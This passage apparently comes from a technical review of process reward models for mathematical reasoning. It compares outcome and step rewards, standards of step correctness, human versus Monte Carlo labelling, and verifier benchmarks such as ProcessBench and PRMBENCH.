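Here Δ² measures how different the good and bad cases are immediately after the step. With a million solutions and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the data at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. A 20-step solution is well within both horizons, so the limit matters mainly for long traces. If η is 1, the difference doesn't fade and there is no limit of this kind.

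Sampling several continuations from the same starting point has limited benefit because they share early mistakes. On grade-school problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between their outcomes. At that level, even a very large number of continuations is equivalent to only about two independent ones.

Checks partway through a trace are another remedy, and they don't require a label on every step. Each check gives the learner a basis for judging the earlier steps before it reaches the answer. With a horizon of 32 steps, a 100-step trace needs at least three such checks. Emadi shows that even spacing is best when the signal fades at a constant rate.

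Learning from outcome rewards can be hard even when solutions are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Jia and colleagues studied learners that collect their own data. When a related measure of coverage is small, outcome rewards require at most about H times as many attempts as known methods with step rewards. But they also constructed a two-step problem whose rewards depend on d features. The number of attempts needed grows roughly as d² with step rewards, but exponentially in d when the learner sees only the total, because the task is then as hard as a known search problem in which most guesses earn nothing and reveal nothing about where to look next.

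Another line of theory replaces labels with complete correct traces, like the worked solutions that one of Uesato and colleagues' generators imitated. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, show that the number of examples a learner needs with such traces doesn't depend on their length. With only final answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to the length, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the kind of generator. These results are for deterministic generators. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) covers generators that choose at random, and its bound for M-step traces requires learning each step M times more accurately.

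### How the results fit together

As Guo points out, the ratio in his theorem is compatible with the result of Jia and colleagues. A factor of H³ is 8,000 for 20 steps and a million for 100, far above the ratios of 6.7 and 21.7. The two works also study different tasks, since one trains a verifier and the other trains a model to solve problems. "No harder up to polynomial factors" rules out an exponential gap but allows a sevenfold one, which would matter a great deal to a company paying for data.

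Step labels may not reduce the total amount of labelling, even if they cut the number of solutions needed by a factor of 6.7. A 20-step solution needs up to 20 step labels but only one answer label, so step labelling would still take about three times as many judgements. If labellers stopped at the first error, they would read about nine of the 20 steps per solution, which would lower the total to about 1.3 times as many judgements. With an answer key, judging answers would still take far less work.

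Exponential growth eventually exceeds any polynomial, so the exponential limit needs a different explanation, which is coverage. A model that never makes a mistake gets every step right every time. In the data from the 20-step example, every step is right only 12.2% of the time, so C is at least 8. For 100 steps at the same accuracy, C is at least 38,000. The theorem of Jia and colleagues remains true, but its guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. Emadi says the long-chain setting falls outside Jia and colleagues' result because C grows exponentially.

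The theorem is useful for text only if we treat partial solutions with the same content as one state. Doing so can improve coverage, but it doesn't fully solve the problem, because in Emadi's model this kind of merging also makes the signal fade.

The two results also measure different things. Jia and colleagues bound the error in a model's predicted score, while Emadi asks whether a learner can tell if one particular step was good. With a million solutions, a step at the edge of the critical horizon changes the chance of a right answer by at most 0.05 percentage points. Someone who only wants right answers can often ignore such a step, unless right answers are already very rare. In the 100-step example, a wrong first step removes what little chance there was. Such a step still matters to anyone who wants a valid argument, even when it barely affects the chance of a right answer.

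### Where do the step labels come from?

In most of these comparisons, the learner gets correct step labels for free. Jia and colleagues assume a true reward for each step. Emadi describes step labels as expensive but still treats them as the ground truth.

The same assumption supports one of the most favourable results for step labels. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) study how many training traces, each with its first error marked, a learner needs to find first errors reliably. Their bound grows only with the logarithm of the trace length, so going from 20 steps to 100 raises its main term by about half. But the result requires a perfect verifier to mark the errors, and new traces have to resemble the training traces. Balcan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if a generator keeps rewriting rejected steps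 until something passes.

*Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that learn from continual feedback. It distinguishes between marking the first error too late, which lets a false step through, and marking it too early, which rejects a sound one. Making that distinction also requires someone who knows where the first error is.

Imperfect labels quickly reduce the benefit. In Guo's formula, if a fraction q of step labels is flipped at random, the advantage of step labels shrinks by a factor of (1 − 2q)². The predicted advantage of 6.7 for 20 steps falls to 2.4 when 20% of the labels are wrong, and to about 1.1 when 30% are wrong. Consistent disagreement about what counts as an error is a harder problem than random mistakes, because it does not average out with enough data. When reviewers disagree about the first false step, as they often did in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues,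 no formula here can be used to decide which review the learner should copy.

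## What makes a reasoning step correct?

Two labellers can disagree about a step because one of them has misread it, but also because they are applying different standards. Researchers use at least six standards, and one short algebra problem is enough to separate them: find the largest solution of x² = 5x. The solutions are 0 and 5, so the answer is 5. Suppose three attempts begin like this:

- "Divide both sides by x, so x = 5."
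- "Add 7 to both sides, so x² + 7 = 5x + 7."
- "Move everything to one side, so x² − 5x = 0."

The division gives the right answer but isn't justified, because dividing by x is valid only when x isn't 0, and here it could be. Adding 7 is sound but doesn't help solve the equation. Moving everything to one side is sound and useful, because x² − 5x factors into x(x − 5), which gives both solutions.

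### Six standards

A step is *valid* if it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. The division is invalid because x² = 5x doesn't imply x = 5. The other two steps are valid, even though one of them is pointless.

Under the *truth* standard, a step is correct if its claim is true. The line "x = 5" could mean "the largest solution is 5", which is true, or "every x that satisfies the equation is 5", which is false. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two standards by counting a step as an error if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the preceding context. The division is therefore an error on either reading of "x = 5".

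Uesato and colleagues asked labellers to find the first *major mistake*, defined as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing" it. The second condition depends on the answer the problem asks for. The division doesn't block the answer 5, so it is a major mistake only if the labeller reads "x = 5" as a claim that there are no other solutions. If the problem had asked for all the solutions, the same line would clearly be a major mistake, because nobody could reach x = 0 without undoing it.

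PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, labels steps as positive, negative or neutral, and their paper describes these labels in two ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example "a poor suggestion that is technically still valid". In the appendix, a neutral step must be appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution, and all other steps are negative. Adding 7 is neutral by the first description but probably negative by the second, because it hardly seems reasonable.

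The labellers' instructions include a case very similar to the division. In a solution to x² + x = 0, the step "if x is not 0, then we can divide by x" may count as good, but the answer x = −1 is bad because the solution never deals with x = 0. The instructions also say that checking a step should take no more than about 30 seconds, and that a step that needs pencil and paper to check is bad even if it is right. A negative label in PRM800K can therefore mean that a step is badly explained rather than false.

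Whether a step makes progress is also hard to judge. OpenAI's page for the dataset shows a labelled solution for finding the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The first step restates the problem and gets a 0, the neutral rating, because it isn't incorrect but makes no progress. The second step proposes factoring both numbers into primes and also gets a 0, although the reference solution starts the same way and another labeller could reasonably have called it progress. How neutral steps were counted made little difference when picking solutions. Treating them as negative instead of positive led to only four fewer correct solutions on 500 problems.

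The last two standards use the prefix success probability. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, write it as

q_t = Pr(final answer is correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, they have a model finish the solution from that step several times. The soft label is the fraction of attempts that reach the correct answer, and the hard label is 1 if any attempt does. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the soft label is 0.125 and the hard label is 1.

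The advantage, or change in that probability, is q_t − q_(t−1). Suppose a modest model solves the equation 80% of the time from the start. After the division, it simply reports 5. Adding 7 confuses it slightly, and moving everything to one side helps. With invented probabilities for this model, the six standards compare as follows:

| Standard | Divide by x, so x = 5 | Add 7 to both sides | x² − 5x = 0 |
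|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | fails | passes | passes |
| Truth | depends on the reading | passes | passes |
| No major mistake | depends on the reading | passes | passes |
| PRM800K label | negative | neutral or negative | positive |
| Prefix success probability | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Advantage | +0.20 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

The only invalid step gets the highest score on both probability standards. Those scores also depend on the model that finishes the solution. A model that can solve the equation from any starting point has a success probability of 1 after each of the three steps, so every advantage is 0. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a very capable model's success rate can't separate good steps from bad ones if the model succeeds from anywhere. A model that almost always fails has the same problem.

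### After the first error

Suppose a solution to the pen problem begins "3 × 12 = 38" and continues "38 − 6 = 32". The second step is valid because it follows from the first, but its conclusion that 32 pens still write is false. If the solution instead continues "36 − 6 = 30", the second step is true but doesn't follow from the first. In both cases the step is correct by one standard and incorrect by the other, so a labeller told to mark each step "correct" or "incorrect" has no good way to choose. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* describes the correctness of individual steps after an error as ill-defined. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) give the same ambiguity as their reason for using only the position of the first error.

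One solution is to label prefixes. A *prefix* is the problem and all the steps up to a given point, and it is labelled by whether it contains an error anywhere. Uesato and colleagues did this by labelling every step before the first major mistake "correct" and the rest "incorrect". Both pen continuations then get the same label, so nobody has to decide whether 32 or 30 is the better second line.

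If a prefix (the solution up to a given step) contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so the labels can switch from correct to incorrect at most once. A ten-step solution therefore has only 11 possible patterns of prefix labels, one for each step where the first error could occur and one for no error, compared with 1,024 if each step were labelled separately. Marking the first error, if there is one, gives the same information as labelling every prefix.

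It also lets a process reward model (PRM) estimate where the first error is. Gadetsky and colleagues multiply the probabilities that all the earlier steps are correct by the probability that the current one is not. If a PRM scores three steps at 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40, the possibilities are:

| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Step 2 | 0.98 × 0.05 | 0.049 |
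| Step 3 | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.60 | 0.559 |
| None | 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.40 | 0.372 |

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM only on steps up to the first error, so its scores for later steps have no agreed meaning. The product rule still includes those scores, but this probably does little harm when the score at the error is already low.

Prefix labels can be harsh. They count every step after a false one as incorrect, even when the false step is a side remark that the argument doesn't rely on, as in several of the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected.

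### Errors that show up later

The first step that looks wrong may not be where the error started. Suppose someone wants all the solutions of x² = 5x and writes:

1. Divide both sides by x, so x = 5.
2. So 5 is the only solution.
3. As a check, x = 0 gives 0 = 0, which is true.

A hurried reader might accept the division because it's a familiar move, and notice a problem only when line 3, which is correct, contradicts line 2.

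*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for such cases. It checks whether the problem and the earlier steps support the current step (the *incoming* check) and whether the current step can support the next one (the *outgoing* check). If a step passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one, the verifier splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks it again. It then compares several candidate steps to find the most likely source of the error. In the example, a lenient incoming check could accept line 2, and the outgoing check could catch its conflict with line 3. The final comparison would still have to trace the error back to line 1.

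They prove that the two checks together never raise the first alarm later than the incoming check does alone. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since adding a second check can't delay an alarm from the first. But an earlier alarm can be false, because the outgoing check uses only the problem, a step and the next step, so it may flag a break where the next step builds on something further back.

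Mistakes that become apparent only in later steps also create a mismatch between labellers and verifiers. Uesato's labellers had the model's whole solution and a reference solution when they chose the first major mistake. Li and colleagues point out that the usual PRM scores a step from only the problem and the steps so far. Its training labels may therefore rest on evidence missing from its input.

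### Where does a step begin and end?

The flawed pen solution "3 × 12 = 38; 38 − 6 = 30" has two wrong steps. If the model had written "3 × 12 − 6 = 30" instead, its single step would have been correct. Errors are harder to spot in longer steps. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that one block of text often combines several operations, so their system splits the doubtful parts before identifying where the error is.

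How a solution is divided into steps can also affect its score. Suppose one step has a 0.95 chance of being correct, and the next has a 0.90 chance if the first is correct. Merging them gives one step with a 0.855 chance. The product of the scores stays at 0.855, but the lowest score falls from 0.90 to 0.855, so the minimum rule can give a solution a lower score when it is written in longer steps. The product is unaffected by the division only if the scores are accurate probabilities. If a PRM scores obvious steps too low, dividing the solution into more steps lowers the product.

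Both teams put each step on a new line, which at least gives every labeller the same units but can also produce odd labels. Uesato and colleagues print one solution that they would have called correct, in which a labeller marked a blank line before the final answer as the first error. Long, free-form traces have no such agreed units, and the *DeepSeek-R1* team gave the difficulty of defining a step as one of its reasons for abandoning PRMs.

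### Steps that the model takes back

Reasoning models often correct themselves. A trace might read: "Divide by x, so x = 5. Wait, x could be 0. Factor instead: x(x − 5) = 0, so the solutions are 0 and 5." With prefix labels, every step from the division onwards is labeled incorrect, including the correct ending. Several of the flawed physics solutions followed this pattern.

Jia, Fang and colleagues suggest judging only the part of the argument that the model has not withdrawn. They treat the trace as a graph in which each claim is a point, with arrows from the claims that support it. When the model withdraws the division, that claim is removed, so the graph contains an error after the first sentence but none at the end. The label can therefore switch back to correct, and ten steps can have more than 11 patterns of labels.

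This proposal is conceptual, and it requires someone to decide what the model has withdrawn. "Wait" followed by a new method is a clear enough sign, but a model may also stop using a result without comment. The repair option in the verifier built by Gan and colleagues puts a similar idea into practice.

A step that is later abandoned isn't necessarily an error. Under the PRM800K instructions, a reasonable attempt counts as good even if it eventually fails, so that models can learn to recover from dead ends. Someone labelling for validity would also accept such an attempt, as long as each claim in it followed from what came before. But if such an attempt lowers the prefix success probability, it has a negative advantage, however sensible it looked.

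### How far do labellers agree?

Both teams screened their labellers. Lightman and colleagues gave candidates 30 questions and admitted those who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers had marked the steps that could reasonably be called incorrect, so a question could have more than one acceptable answer. The 75% threshold doesn't measure how often labellers agreed with each other. The team also included 10 to 20 test problems in each round of labelling and removed people whose performance fell too far.

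Uesato and colleagues tested candidate labellers on solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and only 21 of 91 passed. The team later discarded about 20% of the training data. Most of this came from four labellers who agreed with others less than 75% of the time on problems that two people had labelled. The team found that these four had usually just made mistakes. It also dropped problems that labellers had flagged as ambiguous, which removed some of the cases where it is hardest to agree on a standard.

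After this cleaning, two labellers agreed on the first error 92% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated, because the team used the same problems to remove unreliable labellers and to measure agreement among the rest. The training problems were also ones the generator usually got wrong. When labellers looked only at solutions with right answers and judged whether the whole trace was correct, they agreed 87% of the time.

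The drop from 92% to 87% looks small but isn't. *Cohen's kappa* corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Labellers' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.915 for locating the first error and 0.34 for judging solutions with right answers. Most of those solutions had no obvious flaw, so labellers who approved nearly all of them would have agreed most of the time by chance. The published raw and corrected figures for these solutions imply chance agreement of about 80%, as expected if two labellers each rejected one solution in nine at random.

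Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has one clear mistake, while an error in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle. People agree well about where a failed solution went wrong, but much less about which successful solutions contain a wrong step. This weakens one of the two main arguments for checking steps, because errors in successful solutions are the ones that can't be found with an answer key.

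Some of the disagreement is about trivial things. The team printed five flagged solutions, chosen at random. One is the case with the blank line. In another, the flagged step calculates that 60 cookies at $0.10 each cost $6, which is right apart from stray decimals in the calculator text. So few solutions with right answers contain a wrong step that even a handful of such labels can change the measured error rate considerably.

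Asking labellers to fix an error was harder than asking them to find it. Uesato and colleagues first asked labellers to correct each wrong step, but struggled to explain precisely what they wanted. Some corrections followed the reference solution too closely when the model had used a different, valid method. Lightman and colleagues avoided a similar bias by giving labellers the final answer but no reference solution.

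### Which standard suits which use?

Validity is the natural choice for anyone who needs to trust the argument itself, such as a teacher or someone checking a proof. The division would fail this standard, and whether a step is valid doesn't depend on which model continues the solution. Uesato's major-mistake standard is more practical when the answer matters most, because labellers look for errors that mislead or block the solution. But to apply it, they have to know the problem's goal and roughly how the rest of the solution could go.

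The labels in PRM800K worked well for choosing among finished solutions, and mixing correctness with progress did little harm there. Progress matters more in a search, where the generator has to choose which unfinished solution to continue. A search that accepts every valid step could keep adding 7 to both sides of an equation without getting any closer to solving it.

Setlur and colleagues go further and argue that rewards for search and training shouldn't mainly measure mathematical correctness, because a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps on its way to an answer. They also argue that prefix success probability alone is a poor guide, because it mixes the value of the latest step with the value of the steps before it. Suppose one partial solution's probability of success falls from 0.60 to 0.55 after its latest step, while another's rises from 0.25 to 0.45.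 If only one can be kept, choosing by raw probability keeps the first, even though its latest step made success less likely.

To fix this, they add a weighted advantage to the probability. With equal weights, the first solution scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the second scores 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65, so the search continues from the second. They recommend measuring the advantage with a different model from the generator, possibly a weaker one, whose success rate changes noticeably between the generator's good and bad steps. In their experiments, beam search with these combined scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model (ORM). That comparison doesn't directly test progress against validity, because it changes both the scores and the search method and doesn't include a PRM trained on human correctness labels.

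Models trained on these different standards are all called PRMs, so it is easy to evaluate one against a standard it wasn't trained on. A PRM trained on prefix success probability would give "divide by x, so x = 5" a high score. A test of finding the first invalid step would count that score as a mistake, even though the PRM correctly predicted that the answer would be right.

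## Can steps be labelled from the final answer, and how well do verifiers then find errors?

The prefix success probability was highest for the invalid division by x, but it is more practical than the other standards. If a problem has a known answer, a program can estimate the probability without anyone reading a step. Wang and colleagues built *Math-Shepherd* on this idea, which became a common way to label steps without paying people to do it.

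### Labelling a step by finishing the solution

The method starts with a model's solution to a problem that has an answer key. A second model, the *completer*, continues from partial versions of that solution.

1. Cut the solution off after step 1.
2. Have the completer finish it eight times, and compare the eight answers with the key.
3. Label step 1 according to how many answers are right.
4. Add step 2 and repeat, until every step has a label.

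This is called *Monte Carlo* labelling, after the term for estimating a chance by repeated random trials. It takes a lot of computation, with 80 continuations for a ten-step solution, but Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way, compared with the 75,000 covered by human labels in PRM800K. They trained their process reward model (PRM) on hard labels, which count a step as correct if any continuation reaches the right answer.

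To check the labels, they judged 160 steps from grade-school solutions by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step, the hard labels matched the human ones 86% of the time. Adding more continuations reduced this agreement.

Completers sometimes repair mistakes. After "3 × 12 = 38" in the pen problem, a completer might redo the multiplication and reach the correct answer, 30. If two of the eight continuations do this, the false step gets a hard label of "correct". The opposite labelling error occurs on difficult problems, where the completer usually fails even after a correct step. If it succeeds 10% of the time after such a step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and the step is labelled wrong.

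Extra continuations help with the hard problem, but they also give the completer more chances to repair a false step. Suppose it repairs one particular false step only 2% of the time:

| Continuations | Correct step (10% succeed) labelled wrong | False step (2% succeed) labelled correct |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 8% |
| 8 | 43% | 15% |
| 32 | 3% | 48% |
| 128 | almost never | 92% |

Soft labels avoid this all-or-nothing rule by recording the fraction of continuations that succeed. But they would score the false step in the pen problem higher (0.25) than the correct step on the hard problem (about 0.10).

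In an exam solution that Wang and colleagues present as a success, a PRM trained this way gave a high score to an incorrect step. The question is about a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by d each time, and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The PRM picked the solution from 256 candidates. The solution's second step gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, yet the PRM scored the step 0.85. The error doesn't affect the answer, because the two sums can only be equal if the seventh term is 0, whatever the first six add up to. The score was therefore reasonable as a prediction that the solution would reach the correct answer.

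### Searching for the first error

Labelling every step is unnecessary if only the first error matters. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first error by binary search. In the paper's example, the first error is in step 7. The search starts in the middle, at step 4. A quarter of the continuations from step 4 reach the right answer, so the search moves to the second half. Half of the continuations from step 6 succeed, but none from step 7 do. This locates the error in three rounds of continuations, whereas Math-Shepherd would need one round for every step.

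The method also stores every continuation and reuses the failed ones as new solutions to search. It prioritizes those that branch off from a promising point, since they probably contain a mistake that the model could have avoided. Luo and colleagues collected 15 million labels, 75 times as many as labelling every step yields with the same amount of computing.

Binary search makes a wrong label more harmful. If step 3 is false but a quarter of the continuations from step 4 repair it, the search moves to the second half of the solution and never returns to the first. Luo and colleagues reduced the label noise by dropping questions that were too easy or too hard for the model.

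They report that their PRM raised the accuracy of a Gemini Pro model on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from plain majority voting over 64 solutions, which scored 67.2%. Weighting the votes with the PRM's scores added 2.2 points, while weighting them with scores from a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K added 0.4 points. The automatic labels were therefore at least as good as the human ones for picking answers, although the human labels were written for another model's solutions.

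### A direct test of finding errors

Picking right answers is an indirect test of whether a PRM can recognise a false step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a direct test, *ProcessBench*, from 3,400 solutions that 12 open models had written to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution or declared it error-free. The team kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, agreed on its label, and discarded roughly 30% of solutions.

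A verifier gets two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step (a), and the other is the share of error-free solutions that it accepts (b). The final score is their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A verifier that approves everything accepts all the sound solutions (b = 100%) but locates no errors (a = 0), so its F1 is 0. One that locates 30% of the errors and accepts 86% of the sound solutions has an F1 of 44, far below the ordinary average of 58.

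The experts also found errors in solutions with right answers: 3.5% of them for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. They counted missing justifications as errors. The solutions came from open models from 2024, so today's best models may do better. But Monte Carlo labelling treats a right answer as evidence that the steps are sound, and on the hardest of these problems a right answer was very weak evidence of that.

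Some of the labels are also debatable. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the team kept, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8%, compared with 80.1% agreement on error-free solutions to the same problems.

### Three sources of labels, two rankings

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen laboratory compared three ways of getting step labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once using eight continuations per step and once using a 72-billion-parameter language model that judged each step. For human labels, they used about 264,000 samples from PRM800K. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each set of labels, then tested each one on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions across seven collections of problems.

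| Source of labels | GSM8K F1 | MATH F1 | OlympiadBench F1 | Omni-MATH F1 | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two tests rank the sources in opposite orders. None of the three PRMs beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%.

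Monte Carlo labels worked best on grade-school problems and poorly on olympiad ones. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them located the error in 12.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 58.7% of the sound ones. You would expect such heavy rejection if correct steps on hard problems were often labelled wrong because the completer couldn't finish. By contrast, a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on the original Math-Shepherd data accepted 93.8% of the sound solutions but located only 7.4% of the errors.

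Only the comparison between Monte Carlo labels and the model judge is well controlled. The human labels cover fewer solutions, all of them to MATH problems and written by a different generator. The human labels still led in finding errors, which is more impressive given these disadvantages. They came last in best-of-8, but that is weaker evidence because the mismatched generator could explain it.

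Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to what best-of-8 measures. Suppose one candidate reaches the right answer through a false step, and another contains a subtle error and ends in a wrong answer. A strict verifier that catches the false step but misses the subtle error picks the second candidate and gets the problem wrong, while a more lenient verifier picks the first and gets it right. Monte Carlo labels suit this test because they also measure the chance of ending with the right answer.

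ProcessBench contains 521 solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in about a third of them, and the public Math-Shepherd PRM did so in 14%. Several public PRMs gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, and one very low score can decide a solution's rank, so these PRMs worked largely as outcome reward models (ORMs).

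This explanation is plausible, but the reversed ranking is fragile because only one percentage point separates the best and worst of the three on best-of-8. The PRM trained on the original Math-Shepherd data also came last on both tests (28.9 and 64.3%). It is safer to conclude that best-of-8 hardly distinguishes between PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues later ran it three times on six public PRMs with ProcessBench scores from 26.6 to 73.5, and the PRMs' average best-of-8 accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%.

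### Keeping only the labels that agree

Monte Carlo labelling can miss a mistake if the completer repairs it and still reaches the right answer, but a judge that reads the step may catch it. Conversely, a judge may overlook an error from which no continuation recovers. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept a solution only if both methods located the first error at the same step. This *consensus filtering* removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on the remaining 40% did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

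The team then filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million and used them to train the widely used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% on best-of-8, and the 72-billion version scored 78.3 and 69.3%. Both were better than majority voting at picking answers. Compared with the earlier Monte Carlo PRM, the smaller model scored over 33 points higher at finding errors but less than two points higher at picking answers. A 72-billion-parameter ORM from the same laboratory reached 68.9% on best-of-8, almost level with the larger PRM.

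Filtering out the solutions on which the two methods disagree probably leaves the PRM with fewer hard-to-judge solutions to train on. It also does not remove errors that both methods miss.

Filtering labels with a judge also changed whether hard or soft labels were better for training. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering and a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. Luo and colleagues, who filtered questions but didn't use a judge, found that soft labels were better. Their PRM classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. The reason may be that, in unfiltered data, a step gets the same hard label whether one continuation in eight succeeds by luck or all eight succeed, while its soft label reflects the difference. Once a judge has confirmed the labels, a hard label mostly indicates whether the step is correct, while a soft label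 is still lower when the problem is difficult.

### Why the scoring rule depends on the label

Multiplying step scores makes sense if each score is the probability that one more step is correct. Monte Carlo scores are different, because every one of them estimates the same event, a right answer at the end. Multiplying them counts the same doubt several times. Here are invented scores for two solutions to one hard problem:

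| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Solution B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Solution A starts unpromisingly but works in the end. The last score, which already takes all of A's steps into account, ranks A higher. The product and the minimum both rank B higher, because they still count the point where A looked unlikely to succeed.

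Zhang and colleagues found that for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, the last step's score worked clearly better than the product or minimum of all the step scores. For PRMs trained on human or judge labels, the product and minimum worked better. Their comparison of the three label sources used the product throughout, so it probably understated how well PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels can pick answers.

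The pattern has exceptions. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM to locate first errors, which should favour the product of the step scores, but found that the last step's score did slightly better.

### Which errors get through?

ProcessBench doesn't distinguish between types of error. To see which types verifiers miss, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o insert particular types of error into correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 step labels in nine categories, including contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular arguments. One category contains only correct alternative solutions, to test whether verifiers wrongly reject unfamiliar methods.

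The best of 25 models scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people and 50 for random guessing. None of these models is newer than early 2025. Many PRMs were heavily biased towards marking steps as correct. ReasonEval-7B, for example, accepted 95.5% of correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of wrong ones.

Redundant steps were especially hard to detect. The larger Qwen2.5-Math-PRM averaged 73.9 on the categories that involve false claims or contradictions, but 50.4 on redundancy, no better than guessing. This is a weakness only if redundancy counts as an error. A redundant step can be valid, and the Qwen team's definition of an error doesn't cover it. The low score shows that a PRM trained to judge correctness doesn't also learn to detect redundancy.

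The inserted errors are somewhat artificial. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so a few per cent of the labels may be wrong. Song and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the scores of seven PRMs and their best-of-8 accuracy.

### Verifiers that write out their checks

The PRMs discussed so far read a step and output a number. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPRM*, trained one that checks each step before scoring it. It writes an analysis and a short Python program that tests the step, reads the program's output, and then answers yes or no. The probability of "yes" is the step's score.

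They also changed the labels. GenPRM's Monte Carlo labels depend on how much a step changes the success rate:

progress = success rate after the step / success rate before it

A step counts as correct if the ratio of the success rate after it to the rate before it is at least 0.8. A sound step on a hard problem might lower the rate from 0.10 to 0.09, a ratio of 0.9, and pass. A false step on an easy problem might lower it from 0.80 to 0.25, a ratio of 0.31, and fail, although the hard label would pass it. To measure low rates accurately, Zhao and colleagues used up to 128 continuations per step. They then applied consensus filtering, which removed about half the solutions and left 23,000.

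The new labels helped a little, raising the ProcessBench score of the 7-billion-parameter version from 73.2 to 75.2. Writing out the checks made a much larger difference, as a model trained on the same data to answer yes or no immediately scored 60.0. Part of that gap may come from the training text, because a strong reasoning model, QwQ-32B, wrote the example analyses that GenPRM learned to imitate.

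A verifier that writes out its checks can also check each step more than once, and averaging eight checks per step raised the score from 75.2 to 80.5. The programs helped less than one might expect, since a version trained only on the written analyses reached 78.8.

General reasoning models can also find errors without special training. Zheng and colleagues asked models to find the first faulty paragraph in a solution. The table lists ProcessBench averages from these works. The models differ in size and starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

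| Verifier | How it learned to judge steps | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | Monte Carlo labels | 31.5 |
| Qwen PRM, 7B | Human labels (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | No special training | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 7B | Filtered labels | 73.5 |
| GenPRM, 7B, one check | Filtered labels and written analyses | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72B | Filtered labels | 78.3 |
| GenPRM, 7B, eight checks | Filtered labels and written analyses | 80.5 |
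| GenPRM, 32B, eight checks | Filtered labels and written analyses | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B | No special training | 83.7 |
| o1-mini | No special training | 87.9 |

The two models at the bottom were built to reason at length, and neither is a PRM. QwQ-32B beats the same-size GenPRM trained on its analyses, even when GenPRM checks each step eight times. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, so its score of 87.9 is a lower bound on what AI can do on this task, and probably a loose one.

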